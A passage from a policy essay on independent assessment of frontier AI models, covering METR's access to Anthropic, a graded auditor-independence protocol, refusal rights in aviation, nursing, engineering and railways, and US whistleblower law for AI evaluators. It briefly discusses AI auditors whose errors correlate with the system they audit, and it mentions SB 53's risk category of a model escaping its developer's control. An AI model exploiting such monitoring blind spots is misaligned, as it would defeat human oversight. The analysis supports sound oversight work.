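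Critics of both programmes have focused on how much control the companies keep. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Before the October terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

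The complaint about staffing has some support. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the November report took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Revocable access is the bigger problem, and more staff wouldn't solve it. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic and kept its access, which is encouraging, but none of them stopped a release. Giving assessors access for a fixed term, and requiring the company to explain publicly if it withdraws access early, would make it safer for them to disagree when more is at stake for the company.

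### Grading an assessor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for audits of AI agents and audits that use them. It grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, what "substrate" (AI model, tools and hosting) an AI auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have tampered with the evidence.

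| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs that an outsider has witnessed |
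| 3 | A firm that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Records made in a protected environment that proves which code ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so an audit would get 0 if the auditor relied on the audited company's own model and the agent's account of what it did, even if a regulator appointed her. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. A named human with authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

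The second kind of independence is the newest idea here. Suppose a system misses 10% of faults, and so does the AI that audits it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If p is the chance that each misses a fault and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a correlation of about 0.44 between AI judges' errors from a study of nine judges from seven model families. If two judges with that correlation each miss 10% of faults, both will miss about 5% of faults, five times as many as if their errors were unrelated. An outside firm that runs the developer's own model may do even worse.

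They also calculate how many faults different kinds of audit would detect and report. In the worst case, an outside firm using the developer's model family reports 8.9% of the faults that the audited system missed. An internal team with a different model and strong evidence reports 51.6%. They conclude that better evidence and a different model help a company more than a change of auditor does.

The study's results depend heavily on assumed probabilities, as the paper acknowledges. One assumption is that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds. In Gujarat, ordinary auditors reported at most about 12% of the plants that broke the particulate limit (7 / 59). If that figure replaced the 90%, the result for the study's best client-paid audit would fall from 77% to about 10%, and who appoints the auditor would matter far more than the paper suggests. AI assessors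 are probably more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, but nobody has measured by how much.

METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit the scale neatly, because Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. Grade 2 for control seems right, since no third party can enforce METR's access. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. If Claude did that analysis, any finding that relied on it without an independent check would get a low grade for shared components.

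The protocol is most useful as a form of disclosure, because readers who see all three grades in a report know which weakness to ask about. A regulator shouldn't yet use the overall grade as a pass mark, because in the model some audits with lower grades catch more faults than some with higher grades.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Central assignment and repeat tests should cost large developers little relative to their revenue, though developers may object to the expense. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, repeating a fifth of the work adds $200,000, and running the pool adds $100,000 per developer. The total of $1.3 million is 0.26% of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, and a smaller share for larger developers. The burden would be much heavier for a small company, which is a good reason to limit the scheme to the largest developers. Delay could cost them more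 than the fees, so the pool should assign auditors well before a model is ready for release.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. An assessor with deep access is another target for thieves, and one who moves between developers might carry secrets to a rival. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

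Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the assessment team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Experience so far suggests that one assessor can work with rival companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

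Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone must rely on opaque judgments. A sensible compromise between secrecy and openness is to give the regulator the full report and the public a redacted one, with a note on every redaction that affected a conclusion.

Expertise is the hardest problem for random assignment. A random draw might send a biosecurity specialist to examine a coding agent, and strict rules on friendships and past employers might exclude most people who understand frontier models. The pool could hold a separate draw for each specialism and let small organisations bid together, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits that need several kinds of expert. Assessors with close ties to a developer could advise on technical questions while someone else signs the report. If only two or three teams are qualified, a random draw differs little from taking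 turns, and most of the protection would have to come from fixed terms and fees that the developer doesn't control.

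## Learning from refusal rights in aviation, engineering, nursing and other professions

An assessor who is independently appointed and paid a fixed fee loses less by refusing, but she also needs to know what she may refuse, whom she must tell and what happens next. Other professions answer these questions in very different ways.

| Who holds the right | What triggers it | Steps required | Does the work stop? | What protects the person | What punishes misuse |
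|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineer, US | Work she can't vouch for, or a decision that endangers the public | Withhold her seal; if overruled, notify the employer or client and any appropriate authority | Only where the law requires a seal and no other engineer supplies one | Mostly general employment law | Discipline by the licensing board, mainly for sealing bad work |
| Pilot in command, US | Her judgement that a flight is unsafe | None before she decides | Yes, unless the airline finds another pilot | Legal authority over the flight; a whistleblower law | Action against her licence for unsafe flying, but no specific penalty for caution |
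| Mechanic who releases airliners, US | A known condition that makes the aircraft unairworthy | Withhold the signature and record the defect | Until another authorised person signs | The same whistleblower law | Loss of her certificate for a false release |
| Nurse, Texas | Good-faith belief that an assignment could break nursing rules | Request before starting; full written account by the end of the shift | Usually not | Ban on retaliation; no discipline by the licensing board while a review is pending | Loss of protection if she acts in bad faith |
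| Certified health and safety member, Ontario | A breach of the law that endangers a worker and can't wait | A supervisor investigates, then a second certified member | Yes, if both members agree | Paid time; ban on reprisals | Loss of certification |
| Railway worker who inspects or repairs equipment, US | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Notify the railway where possible | Not necessarily, as the railway may ask someone else | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Loss of protection if she acts in bad faith |
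| Company auditor, UK | Leaving office | Statement of reasons to the company and the regulator | The company needs a new auditor | Only shareholders or a court can remove her early | A court can block a defamatory statement and charge her the costs |
| Data protection officer, EU | Advice that the company doesn't want | Advise the company, up to its top managers | No | No instructions, dismissal or penalty for doing the job | No specific penalty |

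### Withholding a signature

A licensed engineer in the US puts her seal on plans that she prepared or directly supervised. Cities won't issue permits for many buildings without a seal, so withholding it can hold up a project. The client can hire another engineer, but licensing rules generally forbid the replacement to seal the drawings without taking real responsibility for the work. This makes replacing the first engineer slow and expensive, which gives her refusal much of its force.

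An engineer also has duties when she is overruled. Under the NSPE and NCEES professional codes, if her employer or client overrules her in a way that endangers the public, she must notify them and any other appropriate authority. In Ontario, an engineer responsible for the work commits professional misconduct if a non-technical superior overrules her and she fails to explain the consequences clearly. She also breaks Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990) if she negligently makes a certification that endangers a worker, and the breach continues for every day that the danger lasts. These duties help an engineer under pressure, because telling a manager that she could lose her licence is a better answer than saying she would rather not comply. But the professional codes do not bind her employer, who may still dismiss her.

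The mechanic who releases an airliner after maintenance has a similar power. A US airline can't fly the aircraft until an authorised person signs that no known condition makes it unairworthy. If the mechanic refuses, a colleague can sign instead, but would risk her own certificate.

US railway workers have unusually explicit protection for withholding approval. The statute reproduced in *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, bars railways from punishing an employee for "refusing to authorize the use of any safety-related equipment, track, or structures" that she is responsible for inspecting or repairing. If she finds a cracked rail an hour before a passenger train is due, the law protects her refusal provided that she acts in good faith, has no reasonable alternative, and faces what a reasonable person would consider an imminent danger of death or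 serious injury, with no time to remove it another way. Where possible, she must also tell the railway about the danger and her refusal.

If the railway punishes her anyway, she has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. She can take the case to a federal jury if no final decision comes within 210 days. If she wins, she gets her job back with back pay, interest and compensation, and possibly punitive damages of up to $250,000. An employment contract can't waive these rights.

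The railway statute's clause on refusing to authorise equipment binds only railways and their officers and employees, while its clause on reporting violations also binds contractors and subcontractors. A legislature that copied the first clause for AI could leave assessors at outside firms, who do much of the work, unprotected. The statute also protects employees who refuse to violate a federal railway safety rule, without requiring them to show imminent danger.

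### The signature Allan McDonald withheld

Allan McDonald's refusal to sign off on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known refusal in engineering, and it failed because somebody else could sign. McDonald directed the booster motor project at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On 27 January 1986, the night before the planned launch, the forecast for Florida was unusually cold. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning, while the coldest on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

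NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's team in Utah left the call to discuss it. During the break, a senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, over the engineers' objections. NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, declined to sign it, so his superior, Joseph Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it to NASA. McDonald went on arguing for a delay that night. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

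The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision hadn't known about Thiokol's original recommendation. They had a signed form in favour of launching, with nothing to show that the person NASA had first expected to sign it had refused.

Under Ontario's workplace law, while an inspector looks into a refusal, an employer may not give the job to another worker without telling her about the refusal and the reasons for it, in the presence of a workers' representative. Such a rule would not have saved Challenger, because Kilminster, who signed in McDonald's place, already knew why McDonald objected. The people who would rely on the signature needed to know. An AI scheme should therefore send notice of a refusal to whoever decides on the release and to the regulator, if there is one, as well as to the next assessor.

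After McDonald told the commission about the argument, Thiokol took away his responsibilities. The commission's chairman and members of Congress objected, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. But he had this support only because the shuttle had exploded and the country was watching. If his refusal had worked, the launch would have slipped by a day or two, nobody could have proved that he was right, and his managers might well have remembered him as the man who delayed it. A refusal right also has to protect people who can't prove that their refusal was necessary.

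### Stopping the work

Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command is the "final authority" on the operation of her aircraft. If she thinks there is too much ice on the wings, she can decline to take off and need not persuade anyone else first. The whistleblower law for US airline staff expressly protects reports of safety violations, and tribunals have extended it to some refusals.

A pilot's authority to refuse a flight is easier to accept than an AI assessor's authority to refuse sign-off would be. Passengers have good reason to trust a pilot's judgement because she has passed demanding examinations and flight tests and would die with them in a crash. An airline that replaces her has to find another pilot willing to take the same personal risk. Whoever signs for a dangerous AI model, whether the original assessor or a replacement, usually faces no more physical danger than anyone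 else.

Ontario gives the power to stop work to two people jointly. Larger workplaces have health and safety committees with trained "certified" members, some representing the workers and some the employer. A certified member who suspects danger first asks a supervisor to investigate. If she still sees danger after the investigation, she can call a certified member from the other side. If both find that someone is breaking the law in a way that endangers a worker, and that delay could make the danger serious, they can order the employer to stop the work. The employer must comply immediately. If the two members disagree, either can call a government inspector.

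A single member can stop work only if the employer has agreed to this, or if the province's labour board has found that the joint procedure won't protect the workers. The joint procedure prevents most false alarms, but it can also miss real dangers. Suppose one member recognises 80% of real dangers and wrongly sees danger in 10% of safe situations. If a second member is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, the two will jointly stop

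0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of real dangers and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of safe work.

Now suppose the employer's representative is under pressure and agrees about only half of the real dangers that the first member raises. The pair will stop just 40%. An inspector who settles their disagreements and recognises 90% of real dangers would raise the share to

0.80 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 76%,

although people might remain exposed until the inspector decided. An AI scheme could require agreement between an outside assessor and the developer's own head of safety, but without a quick and competent inspector the developer would have something close to a veto.

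The penalty for misuse is unusually well balanced. An employer, a worker or a union representative can complain to the labour board within 30 days that a member "recklessly or in bad faith exercised or failed to exercise" the power, and the board can take away the member's certification. A member can lose it for stopping work to win an unrelated argument or for ignoring a danger to please the boss, but not for an honest mistake about whether to stop work.

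### Objecting while the work goes on

A hospital often can't stop work when a nurse objects, because patients already admitted still need care. Texas has a procedure for this situation called safe harbor, which the Texas Board of Nursing describes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Suppose a supervisor assigns a nurse ten patients and the nurse thinks she can safely look after only six. Before starting, she gives the supervisor a short written request that explains her objection. If a patient needs her right away, she can make the request orally, and the supervisor must write it down for both of them to sign. She then usually looks after the patients. She writes a fuller account before going home. A committee made up mostly of nurses reviews the assignment, and nobody with power over personnel decisions that directly affect her may sit on it. Employers with eight or more nurses generally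 must have such a committee.

The nurse's employer may not retaliate against her, and this protection never expires. The state's licensing board may not discipline her for doing the work while the review is pending. But she should refuse outright if the supervisor asks her to falsify a record, or if she lacks the basic skills for the task and would put patients at unjustifiable risk. The law protects her if she acts in good faith, whether she refuses or carries on.

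The chief nurse may reject the committee's finding but must record why. Safe harbor does not affect civil or criminal liability, so a nurse who carries on with an unsafe assignment could still be sued if a patient dies.

The quick written request would suit AI assessors. It takes a few minutes, proves that the objection came before the harm, and lets an assessor continue useful testing while someone reviews the dispute. The protection against the licensing board would not help most assessors, because they have no licence to lose. It would help once a professional body could discipline them, since an assessor might otherwise be dismissed for refusing a task or lose her certificate for doing it.

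### Putting the reasons on record

UK law lets a company auditor resign but makes it hard to do so quietly. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must send the company a statement of reasons whenever she leaves office, and a resignation without one has no effect. She must send a copy to the audit regulator at the same time. Within 14 days, the company must either circulate the statement to shareholders and others entitled to see the accounts, or ask a court to block it. The court can block it only if the auditor is using it to secure "needless publicity for defamatory matter". If she leaves before her term ends, the company must generally give the regulator its own account too, and failing to follow these rules is a crime.

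The auditor can also make the directors call a shareholders' meeting to hear her explanation. Only the shareholders or a court, not the directors, can remove her early. For the companies of greatest public interest, a court can't remove her over a difference of opinion about accounting or audit procedures, though the shareholders still can. These rules would close most of the gap in the Illinois AI law, which lets a developer replace an auditor without telling the state why she left.

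An official review by Donald Brydon suggested that the vast majority of auditors' resignation statements contain little of substance, according to *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022) by ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants. In 2021 the government agreed that the rules were failing to produce meaningful information. Brydon wanted auditors to answer specific questions, such as whether the company had withheld information and whether the auditor had disagreed with the audit committee. ICAEW replied that auditors might need legal advice before answering, which would cause delay, and preferred a rule that they always give a reason. Brydon's approach seems better for AI, because a question like "Did the developer refuse you access to any logs you asked for?" is harder to answer vaguely than a general request for reasons.

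The EU's data protection officer has legal protection designed to keep her in the job. Public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, must appoint one to advise them on privacy law and check that they follow it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, her organisation may not tell her how to do these tasks or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports to the highest level of management and can deal directly with the regulator. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, she can only advise, and has no power to stop a company from launching a product against her advice.

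Her protection is also limited, because the company can give another reason for dismissing her. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018 during a reorganisation in which it outsourced her work. German law goes beyond the EU minimum by requiring a serious reason for any dismissal, even one unrelated to the officer's tasks. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that member states may give this extra protection as long as it doesn't undermine the regulation's aims. Without that protection, the officer would probably have had to show that the reorganisation was a pretext.

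### Delegated certification at Boeing

The closest parallel to an assessor who works inside an AI developer and signs on the public's behalf is a Boeing employee who makes safety findings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can't inspect every detail of an airliner, so it lets some employees of manufacturers make these findings for it. At Boeing, they belong to what the FAA calls an Organization Designation Authorization unit, and Boeing pays and promotes them. About 1,400 people were involved in the unit in 2021.

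Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had approved the final design of the flight-control system implicated in both crashes, after a redesign had made it much riskier. Boeing had evidence of undue pressure on its authorised employees before the aircraft entered service. In its own survey in November 2016, 39% of those who responded had perceived such pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

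The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a smaller fault on the same aircraft. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when two sensors gave different readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which was less than 20% of them. Boeing decided after an internal review that a fix could wait until 2020, and one of the employees with delegated authority agreed. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines, and by the first crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing and the FAA have argued that the alert was not critical to safety, so refusing to approve the delay might not have prevented the crash. But the alert was part of the approved design, and the FAA later confirmed that it had to work on every aircraft. A refusal that reached the FAA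 would at least have given the regulator the chance to say so in 2017.

The FAA sent Boeing formal letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to a report by the transport department's inspector general cited in Claims Journal (2020). In early 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties, partly over such pressure. That summer the FAA surveyed the unit. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that 35% of those surveyed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The survey was small, with 11 of the 32 people interviewed raising these concerns, according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). If the FAA chose the 32 at random, the true share could plausibly have been between 20% and 52%. Even 20% would be worrying in a group that signs off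 on work for the government.

Congress had already passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act gave the FAA a say in who joins the unit and guaranteed members direct contact with FAA staff. It also banned supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners from interfering with members' work and set civil penalties for those who do. Boeing reorganised the unit's management too.

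The same Act required an expert panel to check the results. The panel held more than 250 interviews, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some ODA members told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024). ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that others reported safety concerns and then didn't get a raise they had expected,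 and that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled members' findings. Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation. In its statement on the panel's report (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations.

Retaliation through pay is particularly effective because each decision looks too small to fight. Suppose a manager gives an engineer on $150,000 a raise of 2% instead of 4%. She loses $3,000 in the first year, which is less than a lawyer would charge to take her case. But all her later raises start from the lower salary. If they average 4%, she will have lost about $89,000 after 20 years. A refusal right that bans only dismissal and demotion would not protect her from this loss.

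The pressure continued after the reforms. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other violations, that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards.

### How often people use these rights

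Few regulators seem to publish figures on refusals. The Texas Board of Nursing treats safe harbor as a process between the nurse and the employer and tells nurses not to send it their forms, so it can't use them to count requests. OSHA publishes the number of retaliation complaints under each law it enforces, but the figures don't separate people who refused from people who reported. They also leave out the most successful refusals, which the employer accepted without dispute.

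There is better data on resignations by UK auditors. City A.M.'s *Audit resignations jump as sector faces regulatory pressure* reports that Thomson Reuters counted 229 in 2018/19, up from 190 the year before. Scottish Financial News' *More auditors ditching dodgy clients* puts the earlier peak at 367, in 2014/15. That peak came when rules on putting large companies' audits out to tender were changing the market. Experts linked the later rise partly to heavier fines for audit firms. The counts therefore include both principled and commercial resignations, and readers usually can't tell which are which because most resignation statements give so little detail.

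Low use is also hard to interpret. A hospital with no safe harbor requests might be well staffed, or its nurses might be too frightened to make one. The Boeing surveys are more informative here because respondents answered direct questions about pressure, including respondents who had never refused anything. None of these figures shows whether a refusal right reduces accidents. The case for having one rests mainly on disasters like Challenger, which are a biased sample because a refusal that prevents an accident rarely leads to an inquiry.

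### Which features suit AI work

Many existing refusal rights apply only when danger is imminent, and AI risks often fail that test even when they are serious. If a cracked rail has a 10% chance of causing a derailment that kills ten people in the next hour, the expected loss is one life. If an AI model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 5,000 people over the next two years, the expected loss is five lives. But the chance of that disaster on any given day is only about 1.4 in a million, so a tribunal looking for imminent danger would not find it.

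It makes more sense to ask whether the decision is imminent than whether the harm is. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so the last chance to prevent the harm may be on the day of release, even if the harm is years away. An engineer can already refuse to seal plans for a bridge she considers unsafe, although it might not collapse for decades.

Another problem is whose safety the right covers. Ontario's certified members can act only on dangers to workers, and the general US workplace rule protects mainly people who fear for their own lives. A faulty AI system is much more likely to hurt customers or strangers than the person testing it. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* lists two laws that also cover danger to the public. A seaman may refuse an order that he reasonably fears will seriously injure members of the public, and a truck driver may refuse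 to drive for a similar reason, although both must first have asked the employer to correct the problem. An AI statute could follow these precedents.

Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. Railways have numerical standards for worn track, but AI assessors have few agreed methods. Hardly anyone will risk refusing if the law protects only refusals that turn out to be correct, but a developer will struggle to plan a release if it protects any sincere worry. The railway law's "reasonable person" test is a workable compromise, though its outcome would be harder to predict in AI.

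A right modelled on the railway worker's right to refuse to break a safety rule could avoid some of these disputes. An assessor may find it hard to prove that a model is dangerous, but easy to prove that the developer skipped a promised test, withheld the logs or changed the model after she had tested it. A right to refuse over these procedural failures would be much easier for her to use and for a tribunal to apply. It would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every procedure, so she would still need the broader right as a backup.

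Whether work should stop depends on what the assessor is refusing to do. Delaying a new model usually costs the developer money and does little immediate harm to anyone else, so assessors could reasonably be allowed to withhold approval for a release, as engineers and railway workers can in their own fields. Refusing to work on a system already in use can be more dangerous. If the only person monitoring an AI agent walks out in protest, the agent may keep running unwatched. Hospitals face a similar problem, and Ontario denies hospital workers the right to refuse when refusing would directly endanger someone's life. For live systems, the Texas approach of recording the objection, continuing the work and getting a quick review is usually safer, provided that the assessor can still refuse to falsify a record or do work beyond her competence.

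The pilot's sole authority is the hardest feature to justify for AI today. Without agreed test methods or a proven examination, giving one assessor the power to ground a model would mean her mistakes had serious consequences, and developers would try even harder to choose assessors who never use that power. Developers could more easily accept joint authority with a fast outside tie-breaker, but no state has inspectors ready to break ties over frontier AI. Until one does, an assessor's strongest practical power is probably to withhold her signature and make sure that everyone who relies on the next assessor's signature knows she refused.

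## Finding the legal protection an AI worker has today when refusing

An AI assessor who refuses to approve a model may lose her job for it. Most US employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them for any reason, or none, unless a law forbids that reason. No US legislature appears to have banned dismissing an AI assessor for such a refusal, so she has to look for protection in laws meant for other situations.

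Suppose an evaluator works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. The company's published safety framework promises ten days of tests on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. After four days, her manager stops the tests and tells her to approve the release. She refuses, and the company fires her. Few laws would protect her refusal, though several would protect a report to the state's Attorney General about the shortened tests.

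### Physical danger at work

The general US rule comes from section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Act doesn't expressly give workers a right to refuse dangerous tasks, but the Labor Department added one by regulation, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio had refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The Court noted that a worker who relies on the regulation still risks dismissal if a judge later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

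OSHA protects a refusal under section 11(c) only if it meets five conditions:

- The worker reasonably feared death or serious injury if she did the task.
- She refused in good faith.
- She had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment.
- There was too little time for OSHA or another agency to inspect, or one had already inspected.
- Where possible, she had asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer hadn't done so.

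The evaluator fails the first condition, because approving a model from her desk doesn't endanger her. The fourth condition also fits her case badly, because a workplace inspector can't examine a model's knowledge of pathogens as he would a wire screen. The rule might help an assessor who must handle dangerous material in a laboratory to check a model's advice, but few assessors do such work. She would still have only 30 days to complain, and only the Labor Department could take her employer to court.

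OSHA enforces seven other laws, each of which lets an employee refuse a task she reasonably believes would violate it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

### Refusing to break the law in California

California Labor Code section 1102.5(c) is more promising. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, rule or regulation, according to the workplace notice *Whistleblower Protection Act*. To use this protection, the evaluator has to name a law that the release would break.

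Before 2026, an AI worker would have struggled to find a legal basis for refusing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company commits in its framework to ten days of tests and stops after four, the release may well break state law. This transparency law therefore gives the worker an argument for refusing, although it contains no right to refuse.

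Her argument depends on the framework's wording. If the company promised "appropriate testing", it can argue that four days were appropriate. It might also change the promise, because the law gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the justification for it. Developers who write vague frameworks to avoid penalties also make it harder for their employees to refuse.

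She has a better case if her manager asks her to write that the tests were complete. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Anyone who knows that the tests stopped after four days would struggle to claim that exception.

In California, too, a mistaken belief that an activity is illegal doesn't protect an employee who refuses to take part. The employee must show that the activity would actually have broken the law, and the judge decides whether it would, according to the notes to the state's model jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection*. A jury awarded Patrick Nejadian, a former employee of Los Angeles County, $300,000 for retaliation, but an appeal court reversed the award because he hadn't presented enough evidence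 to support his claims, according to the National Law Review's *Employee Failed To Present Sufficient Evidence At Trial To Support Retaliation Claim* (2019).

An employee who reports a violation can be wrong about the law and still be protected. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* tells employers that she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the law was broken. Suppose two evaluators see the same shortened tests and both reasonably conclude that the company is breaking its framework. One emails the head of compliance, and the other declines to approve the release. If a judge later decides that the framework allowed four days of testing, the law protects only the evaluator who sent the email.

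### Refusing to take part in a public danger in New York

New York has the best US law for AI assessors who refuse to take part in a practice. Labor Law section 740 bars employers from retaliating against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or, even if legal, poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She is protected even if her reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

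If the evaluator worked in New York, her refusal would have a good chance of being protected. The company would probably argue that the danger was too vague. She doesn't know whether the model can help make a weapon, because her manager stopped the tests that could have shown it. A developer could therefore weaken an evaluator's evidence of a specific danger by testing less. Her best reply is that releasing an untested model is itself the dangerous practice, as selling an untested drug would be. It would also help her to keep the results from the first four days and any results from earlier models that made the full ten days seem necessary.

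The law's other main limitation is geography. Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, and an evaluator who works there usually can't choose New York law.

### Which employees the frontier AI laws cover

SB 53's whistleblower section protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That definition fits the evaluator well but may not cover a product engineer who notices that the tests stopped early. She could still report a violation under section 1102.5.

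A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes. If an employee reported this, the danger would probably not meet SB 53's definition, however many users the chatbot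 harmed.

The remedies are strong. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

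However, none of this protects a refusal. Suppose the evaluator reports the shortened tests on Monday and refuses to approve the model on Tuesday, and the company fires her on Wednesday. The company can say it fired her for disobeying an instruction and would have done so even if she had never reported anything. If section 1102.5(c) doesn't cover the refusal, a court might accept this as a legitimate, independent reason. The report still helps her, because the timing looks suspicious and she wrote down her reasons before the dismissal. But she would be safer if one law protected both the report and the refusal, as New York's does.

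SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so evaluators on government projects should ask a lawyer whether the developer's contract affects their right to report.

The Illinois audit law uses California's definition of a covered employee and protects nearly the same reports, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed two months before the governor signed the law. The amendment leaves out California's rules on proof, temporary relief and legal fees. It also creates no private right to sue and doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so an employee would have a right with no obvious remedy in the act.

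The state's general Whistleblower Act, which the amendment leaves in force, would protect her better. Since January 2025 it has protected an employee who refuses to take part in an activity if she believes in good faith that doing so would break the law. This standard is much easier to meet than California's, but unlike New York's law, the Act doesn't protect a refusal based only on danger to the public.

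### Outside assessors and their employers

SB 53 protects only employees. Gantt quotes a critic who noted that it leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. Section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect a freelance red-teamer under contract to the developer either, unless a court classifies her as an employee. New York's protection is again broader, because section 740 has covered individual independent contractors since 2022.

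Employment law may protect an assessor at an outside firm if that firm dismisses her. But if the developer drops the firm or revokes her access to its models, as Anthropic could do to METR's staff, US employment law doesn't normally treat that as retaliation against her.

California's AB 1405 bans retaliation against a registered auditor's employees only when they report the auditor's own violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry, according to the text published by CalMatters. If the evaluator's audit firm did honest work for a reckless client, the ban would not cover her reports about the client.

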